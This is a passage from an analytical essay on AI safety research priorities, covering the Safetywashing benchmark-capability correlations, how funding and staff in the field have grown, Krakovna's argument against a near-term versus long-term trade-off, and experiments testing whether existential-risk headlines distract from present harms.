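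Companies that make self-driving cars have uneven incentives to protect people outside the car. Only passengers pay for the ride, and in the 2015 surveys people said they were much more likely to buy a car that protected its passengers. But a company whose car injures a pedestrian may face an insurance claim and an investigation, and may have its permits suspended, as Cruise did. These consequences give it a good reason to prevent obvious crashes, but less reason to worry about a small change in how risk is distributed, such as passing every cyclist slightly closer, because no single crash would reveal the cause.

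Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, suggest signs that a problem is neglected. It may conflict with companies' short-term incentives, lie outside most researchers' skills, mainly involve rare disasters or the distant future, or not seem respectable. By these criteria, a researcher who wants to make a difference should work on market crashes that many firms' trading programs cause together rather than on ordinary lane-keeping in self-driving cars.

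But regulators may work on a harm that companies ignore, as they did after the 2010 flash crash, so looking for a gap in the market's incentives is only the first step.

Research can also help regulators by showing that a rule is practical. Critch thinks this may be the most important thing a computer scientist can do to prevent an existential catastrophe. When the public demands that AI treat people fairly, a company can answer that nobody knows how to build such a system. That answer is less convincing if the method is one year away than if it is ten years away, and much less convincing once someone has published it. Critch values research on fairness and interpretability partly because it responds to demands people already make, and so strengthens the case for governing AI at all.

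This gives near-term work an effect that commercial incentives would not produce. The effect would be hard to measure, though, because legislators have many reasons for passing or rejecting a rule, and a company may oppose a rule even if it knows how to comply.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Companies spend a great deal on making models more capable. If a safety problem shrinks whenever they succeed, separate research on it may add little. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often safety problems shrink this way. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

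They first gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the combination of test scores that best separates the models. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

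Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. They scored every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
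|---|---|
| Recognising difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A) | 0.98 |
| Understanding long passages (QuALITY, used in research on scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
| Knowing everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Matching confidence to accuracy (RMS calibration error) | 0.20 |
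| Refusing harmful requests despite human-written tricks | −0.31 |
| Resisting tiny deliberate changes to pictures | −0.42 |
| Not repeating a user's opinions back | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of two American college admission tests correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low, and they conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined may largely measure general ability.

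The table gives some support to Critch's view of robustness. ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are difficult for classifiers, is the benchmark closest to the odd stop signs that worried Hendrycks and colleagues, and better classifiers score higher on it almost automatically. But a ranking does not show whether even the best classifier is good enough to drive a car. More capable models were no better at resisting deliberate attacks, however, so that problem needs separate work. The same is true of bias in decisions, the kind of present harm that concerned Crawford.

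These results cover only models from 2024 or earlier, and a correlation across models doesn't prove that capability caused the safety score, since companies with large budgets may also spend more on safety. Ren and colleagues did find similar patterns in many base models, which have not had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. Among these, TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability.

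Small details of a benchmark can change what it measures. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the result (lower is better). Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence, while model B is right 90% of the time and always claims 100%. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident. But B gets the better Brier score, 0.10 against A's 0.24, because it is right more often. The other measure in the table, RMS calibration error, measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, and would correctly favour A.

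Hendrycks and Mazeika had already proposed a remedy in 2022, which was that researchers should measure how much a new method improves both safety and general ability. They give anomaly detection, the task of spotting unusual inputs, as an area where researchers can do this. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without raising accuracy. Suppose that, among existing models, the detection score rises by half a point for every point of accuracy, and a new method raises accuracy by four points and the detection score by five. The accuracy gain would account for two of those five points, so the method itself contributed three.

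Ren and colleagues add that anyone who introduces a new safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability. They don't think informal rules for using benchmarks are enough, because researchers have ignored such rules before.

The remedy only partly answers the counterfactual question. It excludes the gains that would have come from better models, but a company might still have invented the same method a year later. The remedy also matters less to someone who cares only about present payoff, because a passenger benefits from a car that recognises strange stop signs even if the research also made AI more capable in general.

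### How much the field has grown

The open letter of January 2015 is the clearest example of support from respected researchers bringing in money. According to the Future of Life Institute, Elon Musk donated $10 million because he saw how many leading AI researchers had signed it. The letter covered both near-term and long-term problems, so it is hard to say which persuaded the researchers to sign.

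The first grants were similarly mixed. The institute chose 37 teams from almost 300 proposals, in computer science, law, policy, economics and other fields, and planned to give them about $7 million over three years (Tegmark, *And the winners are…*, 2015). The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre (Engadget, *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers*, 2015). Nick Bostrom said the centre would focus "explicitly on the long-term impacts of AI" (Oxford Martin School, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*). AI Impacts, a small project on long-term questions, received $49,310.

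Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, notes that some of the money went to projects on current issues, such as AI's economic and legal effects. Engadget also mentions a project on systems that explain their decisions to people, which could count as near-term or long-term work.

In the same programme, it is hard to tell new money from money that was only moved. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* says that the institute originally planned to give about $6 million. The foundation Open Philanthropy (2017) contributed another $1,186,000, which roughly accounts for the increase to $7 million. That money therefore probably paid for projects that the institute would otherwise have rejected. But Open Philanthropy was already working on risks from advanced AI, and might have given the money to another safety group instead.

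Publications have also increased. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following references from 11 influential papers, including ones by Amodei and colleagues and Russell and colleagues. After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383. The number published each year had grown since 2016. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and only a few papers directly discussed existential risk.

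This shows that safety research is much broader than work on extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think that equating the two may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons. Hendrycks left "AGI" out of his paper for a similar reason. But many of the 383 papers belong to older traditions of making classifiers and control systems robust, and the researchers who wrote them may have been doing this work already, without being recruited to a field called AI safety.

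Relabelling other work as safety research could also inflate such counts. Ren and colleagues say that researchers have an incentive to describe ordinary capability work as safety research to win grants, and that people tend to accept work as safety research when a well-known safety team publishes it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh included only papers that stated a clear need for safe AI, but researchers can add such a statement to work they would have done anyway.

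Their search, which ended on 1 November 2023, missed most preprints and online forums, where much long-horizon research appears. It also excluded papers that applied only to one field, which probably removed many near-term papers on self-driving cars. Citations might show which topics attract other researchers, but low counts can also be discouraging. A 2018 paper on robust AI and robust human organisations, which Critch considered unusually helpful to existential safety, had only eight citations when he wrote about it.

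Figures for people and money are rougher. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki that collects other people's estimates, lists about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, around 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and policy. A similar estimate for 2022 was about 300 technical staff and 100 in governance and policy. If both are right, technical staff doubled in three years and governance and policy staff grew fivefold. The wiki's own growth rates are lower, at 21% and 30% a year, so the two estimates may not cover the same organisations.

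The total depends heavily on who is counted. The 2025 figure covers only organisations that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that several thousand people work on major AI risks, including people at AI companies and universities. Both figures probably leave out a car maker's safety engineers, so we can't tell from them whether near-term problems have drawn in ordinary machine-learning researchers, as Hendrycks hoped.

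*Field Building Analysis*, from the EA Crux Project wiki, puts philanthropic funding for the field at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. The Future of Life Institute's first grants came to a little over $2 million a year. Those grants were one programme rather than a whole field, so the figures are not comparable, but funding has clearly grown. The wiki is a weak source, and its total does not show how much came from donors who would otherwise have supported something else in AI.

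### What explains the growth

Near-term work is only one possible cause of the rise in papers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in 2016, just as the rise began, but companies were also using deep learning much more widely, which gave researchers more failures to study. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assume that this wider use explains part of the increase. Without it, even a very persuasive paper might have attracted little interest.

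ChatGPT can't explain most of the rise in papers, because OpenAI released it at the end of 2022, the search ended less than a year later, and peer review is slow. For the same reasons, the rise can't mostly be due to the statement that leading AI scientists and company heads signed in May 2023, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

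Both events are much more plausible causes of the growth in staff after 2022. Capable language models gave researchers something to test and made the subject familiar to the public. The extinction statement gave politicians a reason to listen, since many of the people warning them were building the technology. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of the debate, describes discussions of existential risk in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament in the period before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Governance staff grew especially fast, which these events explain better than a gradual increase in respect for near-term research, such as work on stop signs, would.

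The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and anything industry leaders have said since, came too late to affect the figures for 2024 and 2025, but will make later figures harder to interpret. If many researchers join the field in 2027, it may be because they have seen agents get out of control rather than because near-term research made safety respectable.

There is little direct evidence that near-term work raised the field's standing after 2015. The open letter is the best example, but the explanation of its success comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose project it was. A survey could test the claim by asking new researchers why they joined and what they would have done otherwise. The wiki reports that 37% of one training course's 2022 participants went on to work full-time in AI safety, but that figure doesn't show how many would have done so without the course.

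### Krakovna's case against a trade-off

Krakovna wrote her 2018 article in response to a complaint she often heard, that worrying about superintelligence distracts people from the real problems of today's AI. She looked for conflict between the two concerns over media attention, funding and talent, and found little.

She wanted more work on advanced AI, but she thought most articles on its risks were alarmist and made researchers dismiss a caricature of the arguments. Unusually for someone with her aims, she would have been happy if journalists had stopped writing about superintelligence altogether and covered today's systems instead. The two topics would then not compete for coverage, because those concerned about advanced AI would give theirs up voluntarily.

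In 2023 governments discussed extinction seriously and the summit followed, which suggests that public attention to advanced AI can do some good. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about existential risk have not led to sustained public action, while people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, so they had a practical interest in finding effective messages. If they are right, near-term subjects may be a better way to win public support for AI regulation in general, though the resulting laws might do little about systems that could overpower people.

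Krakovna described funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Donors such as Musk and Open Philanthropy were interested in advanced AI and would probably not have paid for work that applied only to current systems, so their donations took no money away from it. Funding for AI safety did grow, according to later estimates, but growth alone does not prove her point. Suppose funding for long-horizon research rises from $10 million to $40 million while funding for present harms rises from $10 million to $15 million. Both have grown, but the second might have reached $20 million if the first had not attracted some of its donors.

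The two kinds of funding may also overlap more than they did in 2018. The Future of Life Institute, which published Krakovna's article and aims to reduce extreme large-scale risks, announced in March 2026 that it would work with Florida's government to protect families from dangerous AI companion apps. An organisation with both aims has to divide its staff and budget between them.

Krakovna thought that so few people worked on advanced AI safety that their absence made little difference to other work. She also expected the two kinds of work to attract different people. Someone who cared most about social justice would probably study biased algorithms, while someone who cared most about the distant future would study superintelligence. The first argument is weaker now that the field has at least 1,100 full-time staff, and perhaps several thousand. The second may still hold for people with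 strong moral commitments, but it is less convincing for a technically minded researcher who would enjoy either job and would choose between them based on pay or how interesting the colleagues are.

### Experiments on distraction

The complaint that Krakovna answered became more common after 2023. A *Nature* editorial that year urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. One version of the argument is that talk of existential risk makes AI seem impressive, which increases investment, and that the resulting excitement draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that the investment and excitement then made people worry more about existential risk. Even if talk of extinction did increase investment, people could still care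 about present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this question in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

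The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so some results were likely to look significant by chance. The p-values in the last column are adjusted for this. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
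| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If existential risk distracted people, concern about immediate harm should have fallen. It fell on only one measure, in May, when participants rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower, which just missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment, in which each participant rated every statement instead of one from each category, found no such fall. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the June effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is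 possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely.

Participants in every group, including those who had read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is more cautious than the paper's title.

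The experiments are good evidence against the simple idea that a frightening headline makes people forget about biased algorithms, but weaker evidence about public debate. Participants read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, whereas real news coverage lasts for months. A person can also rate two risks highly without choosing between them, but newspaper editors and ministers have to choose because their space and time are limited.

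The main results also test for an effect in only one direction. Researchers who put existential risk first might worry about the reverse, that constant coverage of present harms makes extinction seem far-fetched or uses up people's patience with warnings about AI. Testing this would require comparing concern about existential risk between the control group and people who read about immediate harms.

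Distraction would matter most in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that they don't show what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

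Experts do not all share the same main concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them and asked each to choose the three areas of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). An even spread would have given each area 12.5%. The leading concerns include both present harms and dangers from more capable systems. But the question covered only five years, and experts' worries do not show where their governments or employers spend money.

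Budgets would be better evidence. A researcher could compare what regulators and funders spent on discrimination, privacy and advanced AI before and after May 2023, and check whether present harms received a smaller share of spending in countries where politicians talked most about extinction. She would still have to estimate how those bodies would otherwise have used the money. A government that pays for a new institute to test advanced AI might otherwise have hired more data-protection inspectors, or spent the money on something unrelated, such as roads.
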